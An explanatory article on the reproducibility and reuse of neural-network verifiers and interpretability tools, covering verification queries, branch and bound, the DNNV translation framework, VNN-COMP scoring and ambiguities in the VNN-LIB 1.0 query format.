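# Reproducibility and Reuse of Neural-Network Verification and Interpretability Tools

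## What verifiers and interpretability tools do, and what it takes to reuse one

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by a long chain of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on examples, so no programmer writes down the rules the network follows. People therefore use two kinds of software to check or explain what a network does. A verifier tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every allowed input, or to find an input that breaks it. An interpretability tool records or alters the values inside a network, or attributes its output to them, to explain its behaviour.

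Researchers often build such tools for a single project and choose their own formats for networks, properties and results. Other groups then struggle to run the tools, compare them with other tools or repeat the findings. Reproducibility means getting the same result again from the same tool, network and settings. Reuse means applying a tool, a property or a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) outside the project that produced it.

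### The verification problem

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines the verification problem as deciding whether, for a network f, Q(f(x)) holds for every input x that satisfies P(x), where P is a condition on the inputs and Q is a condition on the outputs. P and Q together make up the property. In ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, the networks advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They take five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, and pick one of five advisories. One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Another common property is local robustness, which requires that small changes to a given input, such as an image, do not change the network's answer.

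Testing cannot settle such a question, because P usually admits far more inputs than anyone could try. Verifiers therefore look for a counterexample, an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. These two conditions form the query. If some x satisfies both, the query is sat (satisfiable) and the property fails. If none does, the query is unsat and the property holds. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) explains that the labels come from the community that builds solvers for logical formulas. They confuse newcomers because "unsat" is the desired result.

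Many verifiers also return "unknown", because a search that finds no counterexample is not in itself a proof. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) stress that a verifier has to show that no counterexample can exist, which is much harder than failing to find one.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches sat or unsat. Some papers use "sound" slightly differently. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires that every counterexample a sound verifier reports be genuine. Bunel and colleagues call methods that can only refute properties "unsound", even though such a method never declares a false property proved if it answers "unknown" whenever its search fails.

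Some tools are unsound by design. SobolBox, a one-person entry in the 2026 round of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, samples inputs and refines the most extreme ones to estimate the range of the outputs. It returns unsat when that estimated range contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so the tool's developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Someone who reads only "unsat" in a results file cannot tell such an answer from a proof.

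### A network small enough to verify by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in these benchmarks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The property to verify is "y is at most 1". It holds because the network computes the distance between x1 and x2, and two numbers between 0 and 1 are never more than 1 apart. A verifier has to check the property using only the network's arithmetic.

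Most verifiers start with bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, ranges that are certain to contain the network's values. Interval arithmetic is its simplest form. Here it runs as follows:

1. x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, and so does x2 − x1.
2. After the ReLU step, each of the two values lies between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2.

The result is correct but too loose. For y to reach 2, both x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 would have to equal 1, which is impossible because each is the negative of the other. Interval arithmetic treats the two values separately, so it does not account for this relationship. A verifier that stops here has neither a proof nor a counterexample and must return "unknown".

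One split, on the sign of x1 − x2, is enough to answer the query. If x1 − x2 is at least 0, the second ReLU outputs 0, the first outputs x1 − x2, and y is at most 1. If x1 − x2 is at most 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, the second outputs x2 − x1, and y is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the query "is there an allowed input with y greater than 1?" is unsat.

This is a small example of branch and bound. In the scheme that Bunel and colleagues set out, the verifier splits a query into smaller ones, computes bounds for each, discards those whose bounds rule out a counterexample and splits the rest again. It stops early if it finds an input that violates the property. The verifier can split on the sign of a value entering a ReLU, as above, or on the inputs themselves. Splitting both input ranges of the example at 0.5 also works, but it takes four cases instead of two. On large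 networks the number of cases can grow quickly, because each ReLU whose input sign is still undetermined can double it.

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its two end points. Adding these lines for the two ReLUs in the example gives (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1, which completes the proof without splitting. Bunel and colleagues work through a nearly identical network, where an early verifier called Planet also finishes before any splitting because it tightens the interval bounds with linear constraints. An answer of "unknown" therefore depends on the verifier as well as the query, and two sound verifiers can return different answers to the same query without either being wrong.

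In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple, an entry its developer wrote as a baseline, searched for counterexamples and then tried bound propagation with linear bounds, without splitting. It returned unsat 544 times. The winner, α,β-CROWN, adds branch and bound to the same family of bounds and returned unsat 1,982 times. The two were much closer on sat answers, where a good search suffices, with 1,007 for SuperSimple and 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. Splitting probably accounts for a good part of the gap in unsat answers, but not all of it, because α,β-CROWN also used a graphics processor and SuperSimple did not.

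A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle every query only if it has unlimited time. On one set of image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

### The parts of a verification run

Repeating the proof above with a real tool requires the same network file, query, verifier, verifier settings and method of reporting the answer.

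The network file is now usually in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format. ONNX stores a network as a graph in which each node applies an operator, such as matrix multiplication, to the results of earlier nodes. The weights are stored in the graph as constants. The example could be written as three nodes: a matrix multiplication that produces x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, a ReLU, and a second matrix multiplication that adds the two results. It could also be written as a subtraction followed by an absolute value. A verifier that supports matrix multiplication and ReLU but not absolute value can read only the first file, even though both compute the same y.

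Operators also change over time. ONNX has revised its addition operator, Add, in versions 6, 7, 13 and 14 of its operator set, and each file declares which version of the set it follows. The ONNX specification requires software to support every operator in the declared sets or reject the file, but in practice verifiers support only some operators. Bright, a verifier under development at the University of Kent, supports fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. It entered 11 benchmarks in the 2026 competition, while α,β-CROWN entered 24.

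The query sits in a separate file, for which most verifiers now accept VNN-LIB, a shared query language. Small details in it carry weight. The opposite of "y is at most 1" is "y is greater than 1". With "greater than or equal to" the same query becomes sat, because the inputs 1 and 0 give exactly 1. Agate, another new verifier, entered the competition with a parser that did not yet accept strict inequalities, so it could not have read the example's query as it stands. (An output that lands exactly on the limit is also where the rounding of floating-point arithmetic can change the verdict.)

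Settings include the time limit, the hardware, the numerical precision and the rules for choosing splits. The competition fixes the time limit for each query and lets teams choose their own parameters. The team behind the verifier NNV tailors its method to each benchmark, while the NeuralSAT team reports using no tuning. A tuned tool's published answer is hard to reproduce for someone who knows only the tool's name.

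An outsider can check a sat answer more easily than an unsat one. A sat answer should come with a counterexample, which the reader can test by running the network on it. An unsat answer usually comes with nothing to check, so the reader has to trust the verifier's code. In the example, the two-case argument would serve as a checkable proof. Ladner and colleagues list requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal of the competition.

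### What an interpretability tool does

A verifier covers all allowed inputs but does not examine how the network reaches its output. Interpretability tools run the network on chosen inputs and examine its activations, the values computed between input and output. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) lists three core operations: recording activations, attributing a behaviour to particular parts of the network, and intervening on those parts to see whether the behaviour changes.

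The small network can show all three. With x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.3, the ReLUs output 0.5 and 0, and y is 0.5. Recording gives the pair (0.5, 0). Attribution assigns the whole output to the first ReLU. To test this, the researcher makes an ablation, replacing an activation with a fixed or average value. Setting the first ReLU's output to 0 brings y down from 0.5 to 0, whereas setting the second to 0 changes nothing. (An average in place of 0 would give other numbers.)

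The second ReLU also matters, because swapping the two inputs swaps the roles of the ReLUs. The finding holds for the inputs the researcher tried, so anyone repeating it needs those inputs and the exact form of the ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues caution that without an intervention, the evidence for an attribution is only correlational.

A verifier needs a mathematical rule for every operator in a model, while an interpretability tool needs a name for each place where it stops the running model to read a value and often write a new one. These names differ between language models. Dumas (2025) points out in *nnterp* that the widely used Hugging Face library puts the layers of GPT-2 under "transformer.h" and those of Llama under "model.layers". Code written for one model therefore fails on the other, even where both have a part that does the same job.

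### Three aims that need different things

People who call a tool reusable may have any of three aims in mind, and success at one does not bring the others.

Repeating a result is the narrowest form of reuse. It requires the original code, data, software versions and settings, none of which need updating. Even this often fails. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 30 pieces of interpretability research by running their code, and found at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90% of them. Typical causes were missing packages, trouble loading models and mismatched array shapes. In one case the code ran but produced a correlation of 0.72 instead of the original 0.66. AI agents produced 20 of the 30 pieces, and one failed check in any of three evaluation runs was enough to count as a failure, so the 90% figure is not a rate for published papers.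 However, the ten repositories written by people had the same kinds of execution error.

Running a tool on a new network is harder than reproducing its published results, because the network may contain operators, names or sizes that the tool's developers never encountered. Freezing the software does not help with this and may make it harder. For this reason, the α,β-CROWN team keeps two public versions, one only for reproducing its competition results and a main version for everything else.

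Feeding one tool's output to another requires the output to have the same meaning in both. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe how interpretability researchers do this by mapping one library's component names to another's and converting results between formats. A similar problem arises in verification, where a proof that y is at most 1 may be one step in a larger proof about an aircraft. The larger proof must then include a definition of what y measures.

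Formats were the earliest obstacle to running verifiers on other people's networks. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) addressed this by translating one problem into the input formats of thirteen verifiers. VNN-LIB 1.0 instead offered a common query format, but it had no formal grammar, so tools read it in slightly different ways. Version 2.0 adds the grammar, but its queries still refer to ONNX files, and ONNX has no formal definition of what its operators compute, as *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) acknowledges. Vehicle and CAISAR are higher-level specification languages that let people write a property once for several tools instead of writing each query by hand. Vehicle also helps link verification to proofs about a larger system.

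Verifiers that share a format can still give wrong answers. Most benchmarks lack known correct answers, so *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs queries whose answers are mathematically proven in advance. Auto-Verify is meant to make it easier to install and tune several verifiers at once. The developers of vibecheck and n2v wrote new verifiers, which raises the question of when writing a new one takes less work than reusing an existing one. Among interpretability tools, nnterp addresses inconsistent naming across language models, while CircuitKIT and Murano are meant for studies whose separate steps are hard to combine, rerun and compare.

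## How DNNV translated one problem for thirteen incompatible verifiers

In 2021, trying a second verifier on the same problem usually meant writing the problem out again. Shriver and colleagues, who built the translation framework DNNV at the University of Virginia, listed what thirteen verifiers accepted as input:

| Verifier | Network | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | its own NNET format | the verifier's source code |
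| Neurify | a different NNET format | the verifier's source code |
| Planet, BaB, BaBSB | RLV file | the same RLV file |
| MIPVerify | Julia code | Julia code |
| DeepZono, DeepPoly, RefineZono, RefinePoly | part of ONNX, or two formats of their shared toolkit, ERAN | ERAN's Python interface |
| Marabou | Reluplex's NNET, or part of ONNX | its own Python interface |
| nnenum | part of ONNX | its own Python interface |
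| VeriNet | Neurify's NNET, or part of ONNX | its own Python interface |

Reluplex and Neurify hard-coded their properties. To check a new kind of property with Neurify, users had to add it to the source code and recompile the verifier. The Python and Julia interfaces were easier to use, but a script written for one did not work with the others.

### Benchmarks that stayed with their first verifier

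The ACAS Xu aircraft benchmark shows how much repeated work this caused. It consists of 45 small networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons, and ten properties. The first property requires the network's score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when an intruder is more than 55,947.69 feet away and slower than 60 feet per second, and one's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more.

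Reluplex's developers released the networks in their NNET format and wrote a custom version of the verifier for each property. Later users converted the whole benchmark to RLV for BaB and BaBSB. The version for RefineZono stored the networks as ONNX files but put the properties in source code again. In *SOCRATES*, Pham, Li and Sun (2020) converted the networks and properties to their own JSON format. Shriver and colleagues then made another version for DNNV.

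Each conversion can accidentally change the problem. Pham and colleagues write the distance limit for the second ACAS Xu property in feet, as 55,947.691, but the counterexample they report gives the distance as 0.6, apparently because the network works on rescaled inputs. Reluplex's files include the scaling constants. Someone who copied the weights and limits but not these constants would verify a different property.

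By contrast, nobody converted the DAVE benchmark. Neurify's developers had used it to verify a driving network with 10,276 neurons, far larger than any ACAS Xu network. The benchmark's 200 properties limit how much the output may change when the camera image changes in one of four ways: a bounded change to every pixel, a bounded total change, brightening, or a change of contrast. Shriver and colleagues call it a "potentially great benchmark" that nobody had used with another verifier because of its format.

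### Why ONNX alone did not solve the problem

Seven of the thirteen verifiers could already read ONNX files, but each supported a different subset of ONNX's operators. Shriver and colleagues counted 22 for ERAN, 15 for nnenum, and 12 each for Marabou and VeriNet. The property still had to go through one of four Python interfaces.

DNNV's reader handled 31 operators, including all those that the other tools could read. Its main contribution was to rewrite networks and properties into forms that the target verifier could accept. Without this, the broader operator support would not have helped much, since the verifier still had to process the network.

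### Writing the property and simplifying the network

A DNNV user supplies a network as an ONNX file, the name of a verifier and a property written in DNNP, the framework's specification language. A DNNP file is a short Python program that ends in a logical formula. The paper's example loads one picture from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and requires the network to give the same label to every image within a distance e of it. The network appears only as N. The user chooses the network file and the value of e when running DNNV, so one property file can serve many networks.

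DNNP can import any Python package, including the code that prepared the images for training, which helps keep the scaling right. The example network takes pixel values shifted by 0.286 and divided by 0.353, so the DNNP file also divides the limit e by 0.353. A limit of 0.1 on the original pixel scale becomes about 0.283.

Relying on Python also has drawbacks. In *Vehicle*, their paper on a later specification language, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) object that DNNP has no types and takes its meaning from Python, which makes it hard to connect to theorem provers or to use from languages such as C++. A property that downloads its test image from a dataset also works only while that dataset and the packages that load it remain available.

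Next, DNNV simplifies the network without changing the function it computes. Its main example is batch normalisation, a step that recentres and rescales a layer's values. With mean m, variance v, scale γ and shift β, it turns a value z into γ(z − m)/√v + β. If the step before it is a convolution with weights W and bias b, Shriver and colleagues replace both with a single convolution:

W′ = (γ/√v) · W

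b′ = (γ/√v) · b + β − γm/√v

For example, a convolution with a single weight of 2 and a bias of 1 might be followed by batch normalisation with m = 3, v = 4, γ = 6 and β = 5. Since γ/√v is 3, the merged convolution has a weight of 6 and a bias of 3 + 5 − 9 = −1. For an input of 2, the original convolution gives 5, which batch normalisation turns into 6 × (5 − 3)/2 + 5 = 11. The merged convolution also gives 6 × 2 − 1 = 11. (The formulas leave out a tiny constant that software adds to v to avoid dividing by zero.) This merging lets Neurify and Marabou run on networks with batch normalisation, even though neither supports it.

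DNNV had six other simplifications in 2021. Most made simple changes, such as deleting operators that do nothing or merging a matrix multiplication and the addition after it into one operator. None removed residual connections, which carry a layer's values past later layers and add them back in, so many verifiers still could not handle networks with such connections.

Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) later took simplification further in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*. Their tool, REDNet, rewrites residual networks as a plain sequence of linear and ReLU layers and saves the result in ONNX. It also removes or merges ReLUs whose input sign never changes over the allowed inputs. This reduced the number of ReLUs by a factor of 10.6 on average and made α,β-CROWN about 1.5 times faster. Unlike DNNV's simplifications, which hold for every input, REDNet's smaller network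 matches the original only on the allowed inputs, so a query about a different region needs a new reduction.

### Turning other properties into robustness

Some verifiers accept only one kind of property. MIPVerify, for example, accepts only local robustness. To use these verifiers on other properties, DNNV encodes the property in the network, a technique called property reduction.

Shriver and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier for ten kinds of clothing. The property is that whenever the network labels an image "coat", the score for "pullover" is at least as high as the score for "sneaker". MIPVerify cannot take this property as it stands. DNNV converts it as follows:

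1. It negates the property. A violation is an allowed image that the network labels "coat" while the pullover score is below the sneaker score.
2. It writes the violation as linear inequalities. "Coat wins" becomes nine of them, each stating that another class's score minus the coat score is at most 0. The tenth states that pullover minus sneaker is below 0.
3. It adds a layer to the end of the network with one ReLU per inequality. Each ReLU gives 0 if its inequality holds and a positive number if it does not.
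4. It adds a final layer with two outputs. The first is the sum of the ten ReLUs and the second is always 0.

The new property requires the first output to be greater than the second for every allowed image. Suppose the scores are 5 for coat, 1 for pullover and 2 for sneaker, with all others lower. All ten inequalities hold, the sum is 0, and the new property correctly fails. If the pullover score is 3 instead, the tenth ReLU gives about 1 and the new property holds for that image. In effect, the longer network has two classes, "no violation" and "violation", and the verifier has an ordinary robustness problem, which is to prove that the network always outputs "no violation".

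When a property can fail in several separate ways, DNNV produces one such problem for each, and the original property holds only if all of them do.

DNNV translates strict inequalities imperfectly, replacing "below 0" with "at most the largest representable number below 0". Shriver and colleagues acknowledge that such a number exists in floating-point arithmetic but not among the real numbers. A verifier that reasons about real numbers therefore receives a very slightly different query.

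### Translating the problem and checking the answer

DNNV then writes the simplified network and the reduced property in the target verifier's format, runs the verifier and converts its output to sat, unsat, unknown or error. About 2,000 of the framework's 8,400 lines of code connect it to the thirteen verifiers. Planet needed the most, at 437 lines, while BaB and BaBSB needed only 89 because they could reuse Planet's translator. Most of the remaining code is shared, so adding a verifier took much less work than writing a converter for every benchmark.

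If the verifier reports sat, DNNV runs the network on the returned counterexample to confirm that it breaks the property. This catches some translation mistakes and verifier faults. DNNV does not check unsat answers this way, so if the translation has left out some of the allowed inputs, a correct proof about the rest looks exactly like a proof of the original property.

Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dnnv* lists several repairs to this part of the code. In one release, DNNV's developers fixed the negation of comparisons between lists of numbers. The negation of "every value is below its limit" is "at least one value is not", which must be expanded into cases joined by "or", and earlier versions did not do this. In another release, they fixed a bug in how DNNV handled output conditions written in VNN-LIB.

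### What the count of supported pairs measures

To measure how much DNNV helps, Shriver and colleagues collected 19 benchmarks from the published evaluations of the thirteen verifiers, giving 247 pairs of verifier and benchmark. They excluded 24 pairs because the networks use activation functions other than ReLU that the verifier cannot handle, which left 223. DNNV raised the number of pairs that worked from 68 (30%) to 166 (74%). Planet worked on 16 benchmarks instead of 5, and nnenum on 13 instead of 1.

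This is good evidence that formats rather than algorithms were preventing many of these combinations. The exact percentages deserve less weight, because one new translation can add several similar verifier-benchmark pairs. Twelve of the 19 benchmarks test the local robustness of image classifiers trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images. The total for Planet also seems to include a vehicle-collision benchmark that Planet could already read but DNNV could not. According to the appendix, DNNV enabled almost all the verifiers to run on DAVE, but the results table marks only about half of them as supported. The unsupported verifiers probably require a separate range for each input value, which does not fit some of DAVE's image changes.

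More importantly, "supported" here means that a verifier can start on a benchmark, and it may then fail to solve a single query. An unfinished early draft by Shriver and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. DNNV then covered five tools (counting ERAN as one), and they ran them on ten local robustness properties for each of 12 networks, with an hour per query:

| Tool | Unsat | Sat | Unknown | Timed out | Not supported |
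|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Planet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| MIPVerify | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Neurify | 75 | 5 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| ERAN | 72 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 0 |

Planet accepted all 120 queries but settled none. By the published paper's measure, Planet would count as fully supported, just like ERAN, which proved 72. The refusals in MIPVerify's row were useful. The tool assumes that inputs lie between 0 and 1, which was not true of these properties, and DNNV detected the mismatch instead of passing the queries on.

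Translation also took on the order of seconds for these networks. That matters little with a one-hour limit, but Neurify's successful proofs averaged only about five seconds. A comparison of fast verifiers through DNNV therefore has to separate translation time from solving time.

For the experiment described in the draft, the team wrote 12 network files and 20 property files using DNNV. They estimate that preparing the same experiment separately for each tool would have taken 60 network files and at least 500 property files.

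### SOCRATES put everything in one file

Pham and colleagues had the same complaint about formats, but their platform, SOCRATES, used a single JSON file to describe the network layer by layer and specify the property and the engine. They rejected ONNX because it was designed for another purpose and lacked features that analysis needs. SOCRATES also ran its algorithms, including a version of DeepPoly, inside the platform, whereas DNNV called the original tools.

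DNNV's property language could express properties that most verifiers of the time could not, such as conditions on two inputs at once. One example is "two applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute get the same answer". The repository held 12,347 tasks, but 10,000 of them concerned one image classifier.

Shriver and colleagues objected that a combined file stores the network again for every property and that users would need new converters to produce it. The objection about duplication seems weaker, because a SOCRATES file can point to weights stored elsewhere. Pham and colleagues offered automatic conversion from popular training frameworks to address the need for converters, but those frameworks could already export to ONNX, and DNNV did not have to maintain that export code.

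SOCRATES also shows that results in a common format can mean different things. One of its engines searches for counterexamples. Another samples random inputs until it can accept or reject, at a chosen confidence, the claim that the property holds with at least a given probability. On the second ACAS Xu property, the search engine found counterexamples for 28 of 36 networks, while the sampling engine accepted all 36 with the probability set at 0.95. These results are compatible because a property can fail on a small share of inputs, but a reader who took "accepted" to mean "proved" would be wrong about at least 28 networks.

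### DNNV since 2021

DNNV is still available, but its development has nearly stopped. The latest version, 0.6.0, dates from August 2022 and added two more ONNX operators and an optional simplification that turns max pooling (taking the largest value in each small patch) into convolutions and ReLUs. Ecosyste.ms' *dlshriver / dnnv*, a record of the code repository, dates the last code change to around the start of 2024. A later record of David Shriver and colleagues' repository shows one new issue and no proposed code changes in a year. The project depended heavily on Shriver, who wrote about 95% of the 321 recorded commits.

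Installing DNNV now takes some effort. According to PyPI's *Deep Neural Network Verification*, the package's download page, it needs Python 3.7, 3.8 or 3.9, none of which is still officially supported. It also requires old versions of several libraries. A ready-made Docker image, which bundles the software with the system it runs on, avoids much of this trouble but leaves out the verifiers that need the commercial solver Gurobi. The image is probably the best option for repeating an old experiment. It is less useful for testing a new network, whose file may use operators that DNNV does not support.

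Most of the documented research use of DNNV comes from the group that built it. DNNV's *Publications* page lists two papers that used the framework, one on generating benchmarks and one on describing realistic inputs, and Shriver is an author of both. The team also built DNNF, which searches for counterexamples but does not attempt proofs. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes how DNNF loads and simplifies networks through DNNV and uses property reduction so that standard attacks on image classifiers can search for violations of other properties.

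There are signs of wider interest in DNNV. Twenty-two people have opened issues in its repository, and one record showed 289 downloads in a month, though automated systems may account for some of those. Vehicle's developers list DNNV under *Verifier Backends* as a tool under consideration, but they support only Marabou. Even in the benchmark generator from Shriver's group, DNNV is now an optional extra. The generator's GitHub instructions use another framework, SwarmHost, to run α,β-CROWN. Shriver's newer tool is a verifier called Agate.

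Much of DNNV's translation work became less necessary as verifiers began to read ONNX and VNN-LIB directly, so its decline does not mean that the translation failed. DNNV itself had accepted VNN-LIB queries since version 0.3.0, before the paper appeared. Its simplifications and property reduction still matter when a verifier can read a file but cannot handle the network or property inside it.

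## How VNN-LIB 1.0 gave verifiers a shared format without a grammar

DNNV translated between verifiers' existing formats, whereas VNN-LIB's designers wanted verifier developers to adopt a single one. A VNN-LIB problem consists of an ONNX file for the network and a text file for the query. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, based the text file on SMT-LIB, the common input language of SMT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula about numbers or other data can be true. Shared libraries such as SMT-LIB, with their annual competitions, had helped advance automated reasoning, and Demarchi and colleagues hoped VNN-LIB would do the same for neural-network verification.

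VNN-LIB 1.0 uses only a small part of SMT-LIB. Cordeiro and colleagues place it within "quantifier-free linear real arithmetic". This lets users add variables, multiply them by constants, compare the results and join comparisons with "and" and "or". They cannot write "for every x", multiply two variables or take a sine.

### The example network's query

The small network from the introduction has inputs x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and it computes the distance between them. In VNN-LIB 1.0, the query for the property "y is at most 1" looks like this:

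```
; the inputs x1 and x2
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
; the output y
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

(assert (> Y_0 1.0))
```

Lines that start with a semicolon are comments. The operator comes before the values it compares, so the last line means "Y_0 is greater than 1". Numbering starts at 0, so x1 and x2 become X_0 and X_1. The verifier has to find values that satisfy all the "assert" lines, with Y_0 equal to the network's output for X_0 and X_1. The file doesn't identify the network, so the user has to pass the right ONNX file with it.

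All input values form one flat list, and so do all output values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels becomes X_0 to X_3071, and the scores of a ten-class classifier become Y_0 to Y_9. The format has no names for a second network or for a value inside the network.

The last line describes a counterexample, which is the opposite of the property. For a classifier with three classes that should always choose class 0, the output line would be:

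```
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

The property requires class 0 to score higher than both other classes, so an input is a counterexample if either of them scores at least as high as class 0. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that users have to work out this negation by hand.

### When ">" and ">=" give different verdicts

The query above is unsat, but changing its last line to `(assert (>= Y_0 1.0))` makes it sat, because the inputs 1 and 0 give an output of exactly 1. A verifier whose parser reads ">" as ">=" therefore reports a true property as false, even if its verification algorithm is correct.

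The opposite mistake, reading ">=" as ">", is worse because the verifier can declare a false property proved. Suppose the property is "y is always below 1", which is false because y can equal 1, though it never exceeds 1. The query uses "y >= 1", which is satisfiable. If the parser reads this as "y > 1", the verifier reports unsat, meaning that the property holds.

Developers have a practical reason to treat strict and non-strict inequalities alike. *TorchVNNLIB*, a developer's account of a program that converts VNN-LIB files to a faster binary format, describes storing every constraint in the form b + Ax ≥ 0, which suits most verification algorithms. "Y_0 is at least 1" becomes −1 + Y_0 ≥ 0. This form cannot mark a strict inequality. For most queries that does no harm, since a network's output rarely equals the limit exactly. ReLU networks are a partial exception. A ReLU can output exactly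 0 over a whole region of inputs, so if the limit on that output is 0, the choice between > and ≥ matters throughout the region.

### How VNN-COMP made the format standard

VNN-COMP grew out of a 2019 workshop and held its first competition in 2020. Since 2021, it has required networks in ONNX and queries in VNN-LIB. The competition therefore used what Demarchi and colleagues call a "preliminary version" of VNN-LIB for two years before their paper described it. The 2023 VNN-COMP website lists progress on VNN-LIB among the competition's goals and cites SMT-LIB as the model.

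*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance, the unit of the competition, as a network, a property specification and a timeout. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one digit classifier with 100 test images. The timeouts in a benchmark can total at most six hours, such as six timeouts of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes each.

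Anyone can propose a benchmark by supplying the networks, the VNN-LIB files and a way to generate instances from a random seed. The teams choose their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final test sets, which makes it harder to tune a tool to particular instances. Each team supplies scripts that install its verifier and run it on a given network file and query file with a given timeout.

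The teams that enter verifiers then vote on the benchmarks. In 2023, the competition had 10 scored and 4 unscored benchmarks. Since 2024, a benchmark has entered the regular track if at least half the teams vote for it, and the extended track if at least one team but fewer than half do. The competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks in 2025, and 24 and 6 in 2026. This procedure probably favours benchmarks that most tools can already read, so proposers have a reason to fit their problem to the common format.

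A correct sat or unsat answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. "Unknown", a timeout or a crash earns nothing. A guess therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above 150/160, or about 94%. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, report that the organisers increased the penalty that year and dropped an earlier bonus for speed.

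The organisers rescale the points to give the best tool on each benchmark 100, so one wrong answer lowers a tool's score far more on a small benchmark. In 2026, safenlp had 1,080 instances and cersyve had 12. Suppose one tool solves a whole benchmark and another solves all but one instance, which it gets wrong. On safenlp, the second tool would still score about 98.5. On cersyve, it would have 110 − 150 = −40 points against the first tool's 120, for a score of about −33. A parser that misreads one inequality could therefore leave a team with a lower score than if it had skipped the benchmark.

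### Dialects

A grammar is an exact set of rules that define which files are valid. VNN-LIB 1.0 had none, and descriptions of the format differ even on basic points.

Demarchi and colleagues require the variable names in the query to match the names of the input and output in the ONNX file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* describes a different rule for version 1.0, by which any variable beginning with X belongs to the input and any beginning with Y to the output. That paper's sample query uses X0, which TorchVNNLIB's fast path would not recognise because it looks for "X_" followed by a number.

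Arrays with several dimensions add another difficulty. Demarchi and colleagues allow two notations. For the value in row 0, column 1 of an input with two rows and three columns, the notation they recommend gives X_0-1. The other notation numbers the values in a single list. They say that this list is in row-major order, which runs along each row in turn and gives X_1. But the formula they print is

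k = i₁ + d₁·i₂

for a two-dimensional array, where i₁ and i₂ are the row and column and d₁ is the number of rows. With i₁ = 0, i₂ = 1 and d₁ = 2, it gives X_2, because it runs down the columns instead. A developer who followed the formula would attach the limits to different pixels from a developer who followed the text.

The descriptions also differ on what the output constraints mean. Demarchi and colleagues use the example of a cruise-control network that suggests an acceleration from a car's speed, its relative speed to another car and the distance between them. Their property lists the permitted inputs and then the safe outputs, −3 ≤ y ≤ 1. Under VNN-COMP's rules, the same constraints describe a counterexample. A competition verifier given this file would search for an input that produces an acceleration in the safe range, find one almost immediately and answer sat, meaning that the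 property fails. TorchVNNLIB also explains a sample file as the property itself. Its converter can still work correctly, since it only stores the constraints, but a reader who learned the format from that explanation would list safe outputs where a verifier expects unsafe ones.

Without written rules, developers used existing code as a guide. The documentation of *vnnlib*, a Python package for reading these files, defines its coverage as at least everything that an example parser by Stan Bak, one of the competition's organisers, could read. Some tools extended the common syntax. DNNV's developers, for example, added if-then-else expressions to their parser in June 2021, according to the release notes on Zenodo, a research archive. According to Ladner and colleagues, each tool needed its own parser, and these parsers accepted slightly different syntax. *VNN-LIB 2.0* calls the resulting variants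 "mutually incompatible".

Neither paper reports how many wrong answers the parser differences caused, so their effect is hard to judge. It may have been modest within the competition, where most files look alike. TorchVNNLIB's developer sorted VNN-COMP files by structure and found that five layouts covered about 97%. The simplest layout, with plain limits on the inputs and a few comparisons of outputs, accounted for about 58%. Parser differences are more likely to matter for the remaining files, and for anyone who writes a new kind of property without a competition benchmark to copy.

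### Long files with no link to the data

Local robustness within a distance ε of a given input can be written in one line of mathematics. Cordeiro and colleagues show part of the VNN-LIB version for a classifier with 792 inputs and ten classes, and the full file runs to a couple of thousand lines. With one declaration and two limits per input, as in the example above, the inputs alone take 2,376 lines. At the same rate, the VGGNet16 benchmark, whose images have 150,528 values, would need more than 450,000 lines. Even a property that lets only one pixel change would need as many, because the file has to fix all the others.

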